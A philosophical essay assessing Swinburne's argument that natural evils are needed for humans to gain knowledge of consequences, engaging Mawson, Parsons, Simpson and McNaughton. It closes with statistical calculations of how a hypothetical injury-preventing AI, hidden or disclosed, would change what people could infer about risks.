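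Scientific testing does not require God to reveal anything. *Evil and the Disconfirmation of Theism* describes how it might work for a poison. Someone with enough knowledge of biology and chemistry could know that certain chemical processes keep people alive and work out that a particular substance would inhibit one of them. She would then have good reason to think the substance was deadly, even though nobody had ever died of it.

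Swinburne's general reply is that such a prediction is too far from experience to be very well justified. He imagines working out a very complex theory of mechanics from astronomical observations. The theory implies that when the planets are in a certain unusual arrangement, a piece of chalk will rise if he lets go of it. The right conditions will exist only in his study, and only for the next hour. He says it would be doubtful whether he knew that the chalk would rise, and that he would know it much better if he had already let go of it many times during that hour and it had risen.

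This example makes theoretical predictions look less reliable than they usually are. The chalk theory predicts what will happen in conditions where nobody has tested it, and its prediction contradicts everything people have seen chalk do. But a chemist who predicts that a substance is poisonous may only be applying familiar chemistry to one more compound.

Swinburne says that a complicated inference has more support if inferences of the same type have succeeded before, or if the person making it has a good record. He adds in a footnote that an inference's complexity does not in itself make its conclusion less likely. By his own principles, then, chemists who had correctly predicted the effects of hundreds of substances would have strong grounds for their next prediction.

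Some of those earlier predictions would have to be about harmful effects, or the chemists would have no track record of predicting them. But a substance can have harmful effects without making anything suffer, as when it kills bacteria or human cells in a dish. Swinburne himself thinks there are only weak grounds for believing that ants, crabs and moths are conscious. If he is right, researchers could learn a lot about what kills animals by poisoning moths, probably without causing any suffering.

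Pain is a harder case because Swinburne claims that a theory can predict pain only if its data include cases of pain. Researchers can predict death from the way bodies work, but on his view they cannot predict from this alone that a nerve signal will hurt. If he is right, scientists could discover without any victims that cyanide kills, but not that toadstools cause stomach pain. Cyanide is his main example of something people could learn only from earlier accidents, so losing it would considerably weaken his argument.

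Scientists could learn part of what they need to know about asbestos without victims. They might find that the fibres scar samples of lung tissue, and that scarred tissue absorbs less oxygen. To understand why that matters, people would also have to know what it is like to be short of breath, which they could learn by running up several flights of stairs. The experience is unpleasant, so it may satisfy Swinburne's requirement that the evidence include something bad, but it is a far smaller harm than asbestosis.

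### Mawson's poisoner

Mawson tests whether natural evil is necessary by trying to describe a world that has none but in which people can still do wrong. In this world a man, A, wants to murder a woman, B. If falling boulders always turned to dust when they hit people, and bullets and everything else were equally harmless, A would have no way of killing her. Nobody could hurt anybody, and there would be no moral evil either.

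So Mawson changes the rule. In what he calls a partially magical world, some objects have two sets of properties, depending on whether anyone is to blame for what they do. A boulder that comes loose by itself crumbles harmlessly on B's head, but one that A has pushed will crush her. Other things, such as small amounts of water, are harmless whatever anyone intends.

A kitchen has a bottle of cyanide, which everyone uses in cakes instead of grated almonds. It has never harmed anyone. Each morning A dissolves a little of some substance in a drink he makes for B, hoping to kill her. One day he happens to pick the cyanide, and she dies. A now knows that cyanide can kill, and he did not learn this from an accident.

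Mawson expects Swinburne to ask how A could have thought of killing anyone if he had never seen or heard of a killing. Mawson replies that God could have given him the concept at birth. People could also intend to fly before they had seen anything fly.

He makes the same point against a premise from Moser (1984), in *Natural Evil and the Free Will Defense*, that some responsible people "must acquire a concept of evil through experience of natural evil". Mawson treats the premise as part of a version of Swinburne's argument, while Swinburne lists Moser's article among the criticisms that led him to revise it. Both may be right, since a critic can restate an argument before attacking it. Swinburne would not now defend the premise, because he accepts that God could give people moral concepts without any experience of evil.

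To be trying to kill B, A must also have some reason to think that what he puts in her drink is more likely to hurt her than to do her good. Mawson thinks that God may therefore have to give at least one person some inborn beliefs about what is likely to cause harm. God could even give everyone the belief that cyanide kills if and only if someone administers it in order to kill. Philosophers can disagree about whether this would count as knowledge, but Mawson says that a malicious person could act even on a belief that was unjustified and true only by luck.

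The poisoner is a good counterexample to Swinburne's original claim that knowledge of how to poison people must begin with an accident. A meant to kill B but did not know that this drink would do it, so his first successful poisoning was neither an accident nor an application of existing knowledge. The next poisoner could learn from B's murder.

In the 1979 passage that Mawson quotes, Swinburne describes naturally occurring evils as those that people have not "deliberately" caused. In the 2004 edition, he changes "deliberately" to "knowingly". A caused B's death deliberately but did not know that he was about to cause it, so the death might count as naturally occurring under the newer wording. That would save the claim that the first knowing poisoner must have learned from a natural evil. But it would also put an intentional killing in the same category as earthquakes, even though the killing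 has a culprit and the free-will defence already applies to it.

Trial and error is less useful for discovering slow or unlikely harms. To discover asbestosis this way, somebody would have to expose an enemy to blue asbestos and wait thirty years, with no particular reason to expect a result. Until then, nobody could be negligent about asbestos, since nobody would have reason to think it dangerous. God would probably have to supply knowledge of such dangers some other way.

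Mawson then considers whether the people in this world would notice anything odd. Maliciously pushed boulders, bullets fired in anger and cyanide given with intent to kill have no natural property in common that would explain why only they do harm. People could still get by if accidents that ought to have hurt someone were fairly rare. But they would eventually notice that nobody ever suffered unless somebody was to blame, and conclude that a powerful and just being had arranged it. Swinburne could then object that God's existence would be too evident.

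Mawson thinks that if God made people too dim to draw this conclusion, their inability to grasp something so important would itself be a natural evil. If people wilfully closed their minds to it, the fault would be their own, but God could not make free people do that. At this stage Mawson grants that Swinburne's arguments together have "some sort of success", at least for people who believe that God exists in time and that knowledge of God reduces freedom.

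### Mawson's other route to natural evil

Mawson nevertheless rejects this argument because he thinks it rests on a mistake about what acting requires. A needs to know about cyanide only because he has to use something to kill B. In a completely magical world, people could bring things about just by willing them. Mawson had at first set such a world aside because wishing someone harm there would be the same as harming them, so nobody would ever decide to do it.

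He later concludes that this is wrong, and gives the example of a revenge fantasy. When someone has annoyed him, he may want to imagine that person suffering. Sometimes he gives in, and sometimes he pushes the thought away. He can be to blame for giving in, although he has used no means that he is aware of. If people could act on the outside world this directly, they could do wrong without knowing anything about natural processes.

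Mawson has found a counterexample to the claim that all wrongdoing requires such knowledge, but people in his completely magical world have fewer kinds of choice than real people do. They cannot harm anyone through negligence, because they bring about exactly what they will. They also have little practical reason to investigate causes. Swinburne values the choices of whether to take care and whether to inquire, so he could say that this world lacks much of what natural evil is supposed to provide.

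Mawson then argues that even a completely magical world must contain natural evil if people are free to hurt each other. He starts with the example of falling on ice on his way to post a letter. A world without natural evil would have spared him both the fall and the hundred-yard walk, because he did not enjoy the walk and counts having to make it as a small natural evil. In his view, people suffer natural evil whenever natural facts serve their interests less than perfectly.

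Suppose A wants B to suffer ten minutes of excruciating agony. If he gets his wish, natural facts are bad for B, because they leave her unable to stop him. If she stops him, they are bad for A, since the free-will defence assumes that effective freedom is in his interests even when he uses it for evil. One of them must be more powerful than the other. A might have removed B's power to resist by an earlier wrongful act, but he would already have needed the power to do that. The original inequality can't be anyone's fault, so Mawson concludes that it is a natural evil.

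God could prevent this only by making sure that nobody ever wanted anything contrary to another person's interests. Mawson thinks that people would then be unable to affect one another, since even ordinary conversation requires people to receive thoughts they have not chosen. They would be "contented solipsists", cut off from everyone else and unable even to want company, and he regards that as a great evil in itself.

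The argument reaches a conclusion like Swinburne's, that people cannot have this sort of freedom without some natural evil, but it does so partly by changing the definition of natural evil. Mawson first defines it as suffering for which no agent other than God is to blame. B's relative weakness does not make her suffer until A takes advantage of it, and A is then to blame for her agony, so on this definition she has suffered only a moral evil. Her weakness counts as a natural evil only on his later, much broader definition, which also includes a dull walk to the postbox.

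Even if we accept the broader definition, the argument gives God no reason to allow any particular disease. A world in which some people were stronger than others and nobody had cancer would contain all the natural evil that Mawson has shown to be necessary. He accepts that the actual amount of natural evil might still count decisively against God. His argument also has nothing to do with learning. If freedom requires unequal power, people would still have unequal power after dangers such as cyanide and rabies were removed.

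### True beliefs, good grounds and finding out

Swinburne thinks it is good for people to have true beliefs about what their actions will do, to have good justification for those beliefs, and to have found this out, which includes having been able to choose whether to look. Separating these three goods makes the exchanges easier to judge, because the proposed substitutes for observed harm provide them to different extents.

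| Source of the belief | True belief | Good justification | Finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn belief or anonymous dream | Yes | Weak at first, better if such beliefs keep coming true | No |
| A voice that answers questions about nature | Yes | Yes, once it has a good record | People choose whether to ask, but have little to work out |
| Science based on harmless observations | Yes | Good for predicting death, poor for pain if Swinburne is right | Yes |
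| A malicious person's trial and error | Yes | Improves as cases accumulate | Yes |
| Observed accidents and diseases | Usually | Yes, with enough varied cases | Yes |

In 1998, Swinburne gave up the claim that true belief requires harm. He also accepted that inborn beliefs could be "well enough justified to provide a basis for considerable moral choice". He thereby conceded the main point in the original dispute, that people could have a serious choice between helping and harming even if nobody suffered natural evils.

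Swinburne still claims that observed harm provides more justification. He makes a fair point when he compares someone born with a belief about hydrogen to someone who has often seen it explode. But beliefs that people have not inferred from anything can still be well justified. His own example is the belief that one is looking at a tree, and people are usually right to be very sure of that. He could say that a tree directly causes the belief that one is seeing it, whereas a future explosion cannot cause anyone's present belief. That explains why an inborn prediction might start out with weaker support than perception has, but it does not show that the support would stay weak once many such predictions had come true.

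Swinburne still worried that people might have tested their inborn beliefs only on good effects, and so be less sure of those about bad ones. But if people are free and know how to hurt each other, some presumably will. Their victims' injuries, which are moral evils, will then confirm the inborn beliefs about harm. Unless everyone behaves extremely well, people could therefore get good evidence about many kinds of harm without any natural evil.

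Swinburne comes close to accepting this objection, since he requires recent natural evils only where people have not lately been inflicting the same harm knowingly. His regress argument says that the first person to inflict a harm knowingly must have learned how from an accident, but an inborn belief could take the accident's place. People would still have weaker grounds for beliefs about harms that nobody has tried to inflict, including many diseases and natural disasters.

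Swinburne's argument is stronger when it concerns the value of discovering something for oneself, because God cannot give people that experience by telling them the answer first. But Swinburne also lists "thinking, searching, and asking" as ways of seeking new knowledge. If a voice answered only when someone asked, people could still choose whether to ask and whether to share the answer. They would lose the work of designing experiments and weighing evidence, which is a real loss if inquiry is as valuable as he thinks.

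Swinburne also tends to discuss inborn knowledge as if God had to provide all of it or none. But God could give people inborn knowledge of cyanide, rabies and asbestos and leave them to investigate everything else. Swinburne accepts that people already have a little natural guidance of this kind, such as aversions to heights and darkness, which he says they needed to survive until they had learned more. These aversions do not stop anyone from studying falls or choosing to walk along a cliff, so a similar aversion to toadstools would probably not do much damage to inquiry.

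People born with the complete version of inborn knowledge would still have to learn about each other. As Swinburne points out, the long-term results of an action depend on what other free people do, so they could at most know what would happen if nobody else interfered. A doctor would not know whether her patients would follow her advice, and a government would not know whether its citizens would obey a quarantine.

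The 1998 revision answers some of the critics, but mostly by defending a different claim. In the 2004 edition, the claim is that people cannot get better knowledge of consequences in any other way "without a serious loss of good".

If AI prevented harm, people would mainly lose the opportunity to discover harmful effects by investigation. That opportunity requires people to start out ignorant, but they can be ignorant without anyone being hurt. A chemist who works out that a new compound would stop the heart has learned something important, and can have good grounds for believing it without having seen anyone die. Swinburne's best reason for thinking that somebody must suffer is his claim about pain. Even if that claim is correct, the pain of a scald from a cup of tea gives a person some evidence about what boiling water would do.

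## Objections about the victims and their number

If people could never have learned what rabies does unless somebody had died of it, the first deaths would have given others knowledge they needed without benefiting the victims. Other people must have died of rabies with no witnesses, so nobody learned from their deaths. Many more died long after their neighbours knew that the bite of a rabid dog can kill. For most of history, even people who knew this had no treatment for someone who had been bitten.

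Even a critic who accepts that knowledge requires some injuries can object that the wrong person is injured, that much suffering teaches nothing, that the same lesson keeps recurring, and that some lessons come before anyone can use them. Swinburne replies to each objection, but his replies are not always consistent with one another.

### Whether the knowledge is worth its price

Stump suggested other sources for the knowledge, and also denied that its value could justify allowing natural evils. Keith Parsons makes the same objection in *Evil and the Disconfirmation of Theism*, using Swinburne's example of rabies. He doubts that the vigilance of the officials who control the entry of pets into Britain, or even the heroism of Louis Pasteur, is good enough to justify the existence of the disease. He also cannot imagine Mother Teresa thinking it better that there are lepers for her to look after,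 since compassionate people wish that those they help had never fallen ill.

Swinburne can agree that people should wish this, since he thinks they have a duty to fight suffering. He is asking what a creator may do, and he compares our world with an imagined "toy world". Pain there is a tenth as intense as it is here, nobody suffers for more than eight years, and people have a tenth of the choices and can make a tenth of the difference. If they failed to feed the starving, most would get food anyway. He thinks it far from obvious that a good God would have to prefer such a world to ours.

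This comparison works against critics who want milder suffering and do not mind if choices matter less, but not against those who want fewer cases. If rabies were just as terrible but killed half as many people, the world would not be a toy world, and everyone in it could still know exactly how serious the disease was.

Parsons also argues that if choices are worth so much, geneticists would be justified in creating and releasing new plagues. Swinburne would reply that God has a right to allow such things and geneticists do not. That would explain why the geneticists acted wrongly, but not whether the plague made the world better or worse. Swinburne accepts that at some point more suffering makes a world worse overall, but says it is not clear that ours has reached that point. He should therefore also be unsure whether another plague would make the world worse, though very few people are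 unsure about that.

Trakakis (2005), in *Is theism capable of accounting for any natural evil at all?*, goes further than either critic and argues that theism fails to account for any instance, kind, quantity or distribution of natural evil, even if a theodicy for moral evil succeeds. Whether or not he is right about all four, they are separate things to explain. A good reason for rabies to exist might not be a good reason for a particular child to die of it, for so many people to die, or for most of the deaths to occur in certain places.

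### Learning at somebody else's expense

In a later paper that Swinburne quotes, Stump wrote that undeserved suffering seems unjust if it is "compensated only by benefits to someone other than the sufferer". Swinburne agrees that victims must get something out of life that makes up for their suffering. But he argues that people usually overlook part of what victims get, the good of being of use.

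When a fatal train crash leads the railway to install better signals, relatives often say that at least the victim did not die in vain. Swinburne takes this to show that being useful is good for the victim as well as for later passengers. He thinks being of use is better when it is voluntary, but still good when the person had no choice and never finds out. On this view, even the fawn in the forest fire is privileged, because other deer learn from what happens to it.

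Swinburne also imagines someone choosing, before birth, between two very short lives. One consists of a few minutes of intense pleasure, like that produced by heroin, and has no effect on anyone else. The other consists of a few minutes of labour pains that bring a new person into existence. Swinburne thinks anyone who wanted the best life for themselves would obviously choose the second.

Simpson (2008), in *Avoiding the Afterlife*, answers a similar example by pointing out that people might choose the painful life for somebody else's sake, so their choice would not show that it was better for them. His main objection is that people can be of use in very different ways.

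He imagines three people who each save Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Bob throws himself on a bomb. Lee, the only person with the necessary skill, disarms a device that would have released a gas to dissolve the painting, knowing that traces of the solvent will kill her. A group of art lovers drug Sam, a bystander, and use his unconscious body to shield the painting from a bomb. Perhaps it is good for Lee that she was able to help, but it would have been far better for Sam if his kidnappers had found sandbags to use instead.

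People whose illnesses teach others are in Sam's position. They have not volunteered, and somebody else's illness would have taught the same thing. Swinburne's account of evidence makes this problem worse, because it requires a great many cases. He says that removing one bad state from the world makes only a little difference, like removing one grain from a heap of sand. If so, each new victim of a familiar disease adds very little evidence, and can hardly gain much from being useful in that way. The more victims there are, the less each has gained from being of use. Swinburne can say that every patient also gives somebody the chance to show sympathy, but that is a different defence from the need for knowledge.

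Simpson grants that the train crash may show being of use is worth something. But being of use could justify a small child's painful death only if it made her short life good for her on the whole, and he finds that implausible. In 1979 Swinburne hoped to defend God without appealing to life after death, which he thought made theism a more complicated hypothesis. By 1998 he was no longer fully convinced that this would work. He says that if anyone's life on earth is bad on balance, even counting their usefulness, God must compensate them after death.

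An afterlife would answer the complaint that some victims lose overall, but it would not show that the knowledge was worth their deaths, since God could presumably give people a good afterlife without first giving them a disease such as rabies.

### Consent and the rights of a creator

People sometimes volunteer to suffer for the good of others, but they cannot volunteer before they exist. In a passage from 1979 that Simpson quotes, Swinburne says that God would not be immoral to presume that people would make "the heroic choice" if he could ask them. Plantinga similarly thinks that if someone would refuse only because she did not know how much good was at stake, or because her affections were disordered, God may let her suffer anyway, just as a mother may insist that her eight-year-old take piano lessons.

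The piano lessons are meant to benefit the child who takes them, but a fatal illness mostly benefits people other than the victim. Simpson argues that someone whom anyone could replace would have no reason to volunteer unless God promised her something afterwards. Her refusal would show only an ordinary concern for her own welfare.

In 1998 Swinburne relies much less on presumed consent. He considers the rules that relatives and doctors use to decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves. One rule is to do what the patient would have chosen. Swinburne says this makes no sense for people God has yet to create, since they have no outlook from which to choose. He says God should simply give each of them a life that is good for them overall.

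Swinburne now bases his case on God's rights as a creator. Parents may send their daughter to the local school for the sake of good relations in the neighbourhood, even if she would be happier at a private one. They have this limited right over her, but not over a stranger's child, because they have given her so much. Swinburne thinks God's rights over people are far greater, because God gives them far more than parents do, including their existence from moment to moment. God must still be "on balance a benefactor", and there are limits to how intense or prolonged the suffering may be. Death provides one limit, since nobody suffers on earth for much more than eighty years.

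McNaughton (2002), in *Is God (almost) a consequentialist?*, thinks this misdescribes what carers owe. A mother who chose not to educate her daughter could not excuse herself by showing that the girl's life had been good on balance. Parents have particular duties, including protecting their children from serious harm, and people who take on the care of a child acquire more of these duties than strangers have. Even if a greater benefactor has somewhat greater rights, those rights need not include inflicting terrible diseases, just as rich parents have no more right to hurt their children than poor parents do.

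States can conscript people and send them to their deaths, which is closer to the right Swinburne claims for God. McNaughton replies that states have this power because they protect people from aggression. He accepts that it might be right to do something dreadful to an innocent person to prevent a catastrophe. But on Swinburne's own account, God could have made a good world with few bad things in it. McNaughton thinks it is wrong to torture the innocent to make a good situation better.

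The victims' suffering raises a particularly serious objection to the argument from the need for knowledge. If God creates a disease so that people can learn from its victims, their suffering is part of his plan, whereas a God who allows murder for the sake of freedom need not want anyone to commit it. McNaughton says that creating a world in which children suffer long, crippling diseases amounts to torturing children.

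Swinburne argues that God does not make people worse off by creating them with hard lives, because before he creates them there is no other life they would have had. McNaughton answers that a person can be harmed by being worse off than they ought to be, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Swinburne's point also applies better to God's original choice of a world than to what he does later. Once a particular child has rabies, there is another life she would have if God cured her.

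Natural evil is also much more common in some places than in others. Tattersall (1998), in *The Evidential Argument from Evil*, objects to the idea that suffering is a warning from God because people in Bangladesh, where floods are frequent, suffer far more than most. Swinburne says that God gives each person a different mixture of good and bad things, and that this would be unfair only if the bad things were too bad or God never made up for them. But if suffering is supposed to provide knowledge, its uneven distribution is also inefficient, since Swinburne wants observations made in varied conditions and another flood on the same delta adds very little variety.

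### Deaths that nobody sees

Tattersall describes a one-year-old orphan who dies under a landslide. Nobody ever finds or misses the child, so nobody learns from the death or has the chance to respond to it.

Swinburne points out that people can discover suffering long afterwards. Even if they never learn exactly when and where it happened, they can know that creatures of a certain kind suffered in certain conditions, and avoid producing those conditions again. But they learn this from the cases that left some trace. Someone who knows that landslides bury children can infer that some of those children were never found. The orphan's death left no trace, so it is not part of the evidence for that inference.

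Swinburne gives a better reply when he discusses fawns. Suppose God let fawns burn only when somebody could see and rescue them. If people realised this, they would rightly stop worrying about the other fawns, and would lose the choice of whether to protect them. If they did not, they would go on believing in a kind of suffering that never happened, and God would be breaking Swinburne's Principle of Honesty.

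On this account, the orphan's death helps make people's inferences from other deaths true. That may be a reason for God not to save every unseen victim, but it is a weak reason for saving none. Suppose God secretly saved half of the children whom landslides would otherwise bury unseen. Landslides would still kill children without anyone knowing, and people would still have good reason not to build below unstable slopes. They would overestimate the number of deaths, but that is a much smaller mistake than believing in a danger that does not exist.

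### The same lesson again

Swinburne thinks every case adds some knowledge. Even a headache can warn the sufferer against studying too much, and it gives his doctor one more observation to support a theory about headaches. Because Swinburne prefers recent evidence, he can also say that each generation needs new cases.

Even if each generation needs some recent cases, it does not follow that it needs as many as it gets. Parsons suggests that half the present number of diseases would keep doctors and researchers fully occupied for the foreseeable future. He also objects to where Swinburne places the burden of proof, since Swinburne says only that God has not obviously set the limit on suffering in the wrong place, and this gives us no reason to think the limit is right.

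The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argues that wherever God draws the line on how much evil to allow, he could have prevented one more evil without defeating his purpose, so the exact line must be arbitrary. Reitan (2014), in *A Deontological Theodicy?*, adapts this argument to Swinburne's theodicy and compares it to the puzzle about heaps, in which no single grain of sand makes the difference between a heap and no heap.

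Reitan also reports John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini's answer that there can be far too much evil even if there is no exact limit. They mention the Holocaust, without which the world would still have contained a vast amount of evil. Likewise, no particular death from rabies was one too many, but people would have known just as well what rabies does if thousands fewer had died from it.

Reitan suggests that God might have a duty to respect human freedom that prevents him from intervening more often, even if intervention would have better results. He offers this as an explanation of moral evil. It does not help much with disease, because stopping a virus would not override anyone's choice.

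### A disease with a long delay

Asbestosis is a useful test of these replies because of the thirty years between contact with the dust and death.

Imagine a factory that takes on a hundred workers every year, ten of whom will die of asbestosis thirty years after they start. Nobody dies for the first thirty years, and then ten people die each year. Suppose that after five years of deaths, fifty in all, a doctor going through the records has enough evidence to be sure of the cause. (The number she would need depends on what else she knows.) The factory closes immediately, but the workers hired in the last thirty years have already breathed in the dust, and 300 of them will die.

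The first fifty deaths fit Swinburne's argument quite well. They revealed a danger, and people could then choose whether to protect others from it. The next 300 deaths were not needed to discover the danger, and discovering it could not prevent them. They might still confirm that the pattern holds in different conditions, or help doctors test treatments, but these benefits are small compared with the loss of 300 lives.

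If the factory had stayed open and knowingly exposed new workers to the dust, their deaths would have been moral evils. But all 350 deaths in the example are natural evils, and only 50 of them were needed to discover the cause.

The delay causes most of the extra deaths. If the disease killed people after three years instead of thirty, the same 50 deaths would reveal the cause, and only 30 more would follow. The victims would die younger, but there would be 80 of them rather than 350. Swinburne could say that a slow disease is harder to investigate and so gives people more opportunity for serious inquiry, but it is hard to believe that this opportunity is worth another 270 deaths.

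He could also say that God had to let the remaining workers die to avoid misleading people. If those workers had all stayed healthy, the doctor might have concluded that she was wrong about the dust. But God could have avoided this with a different law of nature, under which scarred lungs heal once people stop breathing asbestos. The remaining workers would then have recovered when the factory closed. People would have correctly concluded that asbestos kills those who keep breathing it, and that getting them away from it is worthwhile. They would also have had more power to help one another than they do with the real disease.

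People could prevent new cases of asbestosis once they knew its cause. But medieval parents who watched a child die of Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder and another of Parsons's examples, did not learn how to save the next one. In an early passage that Parsons quotes, Swinburne says people can have the opportunity to prevent incurable diseases only if such diseases occur naturally. He also expects the record of past disasters to guide later generations, who may be able to do what nobody can do yet.

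That might justify some early deaths if people had recorded them well. But witnesses did not understand what they saw, and most left no record. By the time anyone understood inheritance well enough to use the medieval cases, they were very poor evidence, and doctors had to learn about the disease from children who were then dying of it.

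## How prevention changes what people can infer: a calculation

The asbestos example assumed that the doctor was sure of the cause after fifty deaths. Statisticians have a standard method for calculating how many cases a comparison needs. The same method shows how much more slowly people would learn which of two acts is more dangerous if a protective AI prevented most of the injuries, and in which cases they would conclude that the safer act is the more dangerous one.

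Suppose act A injures 1 person in 1,000 and act B injures 2 in 1,000. The acts could be two ways of cooking a wild mushroom. Nobody knows these risks, and people can estimate them only from their experience of the two acts.

### Seventy injuries

If 1,000 people cook the mushroom each way, A will injure about one of them and B about two, but by luck it could easily be the other way round. A statistical test is a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to put down to luck. It can go wrong by finding a difference between acts that are equally dangerous, and the significance level is the chance of this mistake. It can also miss a real difference. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the conventional choices as a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, and the following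 formula for the number of people, n, who must do each act:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the risk of act A and q is the risk of act B. The 1.960 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.842 to 80 per cent power. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and (p − q)² is the square of the difference that people are trying to detect. With risks of 0.001 and 0.002, n is 7.85 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, or about 23,500 people per act. By then the two acts will have injured about 70 people in total.

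When injuries are rare, 1 − p and 1 − q are very close to 1, and the total number of injuries is about 7.85 × (p + q)² ÷ (p − q)². This total depends only on the ratio between the risks. If B is twice as dangerous as A, people need about 70 injuries to find out, whether the acts injure one person in a thousand or one in a million. They need about 31 if B is three times as dangerous, and almost 200 if it is only one and a half times as dangerous.

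The table shows how different kinds of prevention change these numbers.

| What the AI does | Recorded cases per 100,000 people, A and B | People needed per act | Actual injuries by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 and 200 | 23,500 | 70 |
| Secretly stops 99% of injuries at random | 1 and 2 | 2.35 million | 70 |
| Secretly stops 90% of A's injuries and 99% of B's | 10 and 2 | No number is enough | – |
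| Secretly stops all injuries | 0 and 0 | No number is enough | – |
| Stops 99% and truthfully discloses each prevention | 100 and 200 | 23,500 | About 1 |
| The same, with false alarms for 1 person in 1,000 | 200 and 300 | 39,000 | About 1 |

### Hidden prevention

If the AI secretly stops 99 per cent of injuries at random, people see A injure 1 person in 100,000 and B injure 2. To detect this difference, they would need to observe about 2.35 million people per act, a hundred times as many as before. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) point out in *Statistical primer* that halving a difference quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The difference between the risks is now a hundred times smaller, which by itself would require ten thousand times as many people, but the observed rates also vary less by chance when injuries are rarer, and this reduces the increase to a hundred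 times.

If 23,500 people do each act every year, they could learn which is more dangerous in one year without the AI, but would need a century with it. Learning this takes about 70 injuries either way, and the AI prevents about 7,000 others over that century. People eventually rank the two acts correctly, but they think both acts are a hundred times safer than the acts would be without the AI. The delay also matters for Swinburne's standard of well-justified belief, because he gives less weight to old observations, and most of these would be decades old.

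An AI would have good reason to concentrate on preventing injuries from the more dangerous act. Suppose it stops 90 per cent of A's injuries and 99 per cent of B's. People then see A injure 10 in 100,000 and B injure 2, so B looks one-fifth as dangerous as A, although it would be twice as dangerous without the AI.

Collecting more data makes this mistake worse. After about 147,000 people have done each act, a test has roughly an 80 per cent chance of showing that B is safer, based on about 18 injuries in total. The formula is only approximate here, because B will have caused about three of those injuries, and Gan recommends exact methods when the expected number is below five. B is the safer choice while the AI is working, but someone who chose it for that reason after the AI had failed would double their risk.

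People could avoid the mistake if they knew roughly what share of injuries the AI was preventing. Suppose they know that it stops between 90 and 99 per cent of each act's injuries. They can then work out that, without protection, A would injure between 1 and 10 people in 1,000, and B between 0.2 and 2. These ranges overlap, so people would know that they can't tell which act is more dangerous.

If the AI stops every injury, both acts look harmless. An onlooker who has never heard of the AI and sees 23,500 people do A unharmed can be 95 per cent confident that A injures fewer than 1 person in 7,800. Another onlooker, who is certain that an AI prevents all injuries, learns nothing about A's danger from the same observations, because she would have expected them whether A was dangerous or not.

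Most people would be somewhere in between. Someone might at first think that A is equally likely to be harmless or to injure 1 person in 1,000, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden AI stops every injury. If 23,500 people then do A unharmed, that result was certain if A is harmless but only about 10 per cent likely if A is dangerous, because without the AI at least one injury would be almost certain. She should therefore think the odds are ten to one that A is harmless, which leaves about 1 chance in 11 that it is dangerous.

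Another million uneventful meals should not change her mind any further, since she would expect them equally whether A was harmless or the AI was preventing the harm. Nobody here has ever done A without protection, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) includes an exercise on why no sample, however large, can reveal the value of actions that nobody has tried in comparable circumstances.

### Disclosed prevention

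Suppose now that the AI stops 99 per cent of injuries and truthfully tells people about each one it stops. After 23,500 people have done each act, they know of about 70 cases in which someone was hurt or would have been. They have as much evidence as they would have had without the AI, but about one person has been injured instead of 70. This assumes that they believe the AI.

The AI might also be honest but sometimes wrong. Suppose that for 1 in every 1,000 people who would have been fine, it mistakenly reports that it has prevented an injury. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give a formula for the effect of such errors:

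recorded risk = R × Se + (1 − R) × (1 − Sp)

R is the true risk. Se, the sensitivity, is the proportion of real cases that people record, here 100 per cent. Sp, the specificity, is the proportion of harmless cases that they record as harmless, here 99.9 per cent. The recorded risk of A is therefore 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001, or about 2 in 1,000, and the recorded risk of B is about 3 in 1,000.

B now looks one and a half times as dangerous as A instead of twice as dangerous, and people need about 39,000 observations of each act to detect the difference. The AI is right about 999 of every 1,000 harmless meals, but harmless meals are so much more common than harmful ones that half of A's recorded cases are false.

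Medical researchers have the same trouble with imperfect records. In an example from *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, exposure to a risk factor doubles the chance of an event. The researchers find 90 per cent of the real events and wrongly record one for 5 per cent of the people who had none, so the risk ratio appears to be 1.46 instead of 2. Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show that even with 99 per cent specificity, vaccines can look noticeably less effective than they are.

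If the AI makes more mistakes about one act than the other, the riskier act can appear safer. With 3 false alarms per 1,000 people for A and none for B, the recorded risks would be about 4 in 1,000 for A and 2 in 1,000 for B.

People cannot find these mistakes by studying the AI's reports, because the diner is fine whether the AI intervened after a true alarm or a false one. People would see recorded risks of 2 and 3 in 1,000 if the true risks were 1 and 2 in 1,000 and the AI gave false alarms, or if the true risks were 2 and 3 in 1,000 and it gave none. A danger that the AI fails to notice is much easier to discover, because somebody gets hurt.

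One way to find false alarms is to let some of the predicted injuries happen. If the AI picked 1 per cent of its alarms at random and did nothing about them, people could see how many were real. Twenty such cases for act A would suggest that something was badly wrong with the alarms, since only about ten of the diners would fall ill. But A produces only 2 alarms per 1,000 people, so a million people would have to do it before the AI had ignored twenty.

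The alternative is evidence that does not depend on the AI, such as a chemical analysis of the mushroom or hospital records from before the AI existed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a similar check on AI systems that evaluate the output of other medical AI. It recommends that clinicians review samples of both the rejected and the accepted output, because the evaluation criteria may miss the harm altogether.

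### Outcomes that decisions hide

Hospitals, banks and courts already have to learn from records that their own decisions have shaped. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the medical version of the problem to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on "verification bias". Doctors tend to give a definitive test only to certain patients, so they do not learn how accurate their first assessment was for the others. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning in 2017 under the name "selective labels", where a label is the outcome a model is trained to predict. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan.

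Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing outcomes, but De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argued that standard corrections often fail here even when the records contain everything relevant. The problem is harder if the decision-maker knows more than the records show, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) says a judge may. A protective AI would presumably know far more than anyone had written down. People comparing the cases it prevented with those it let through would have little idea how else the two groups differed.

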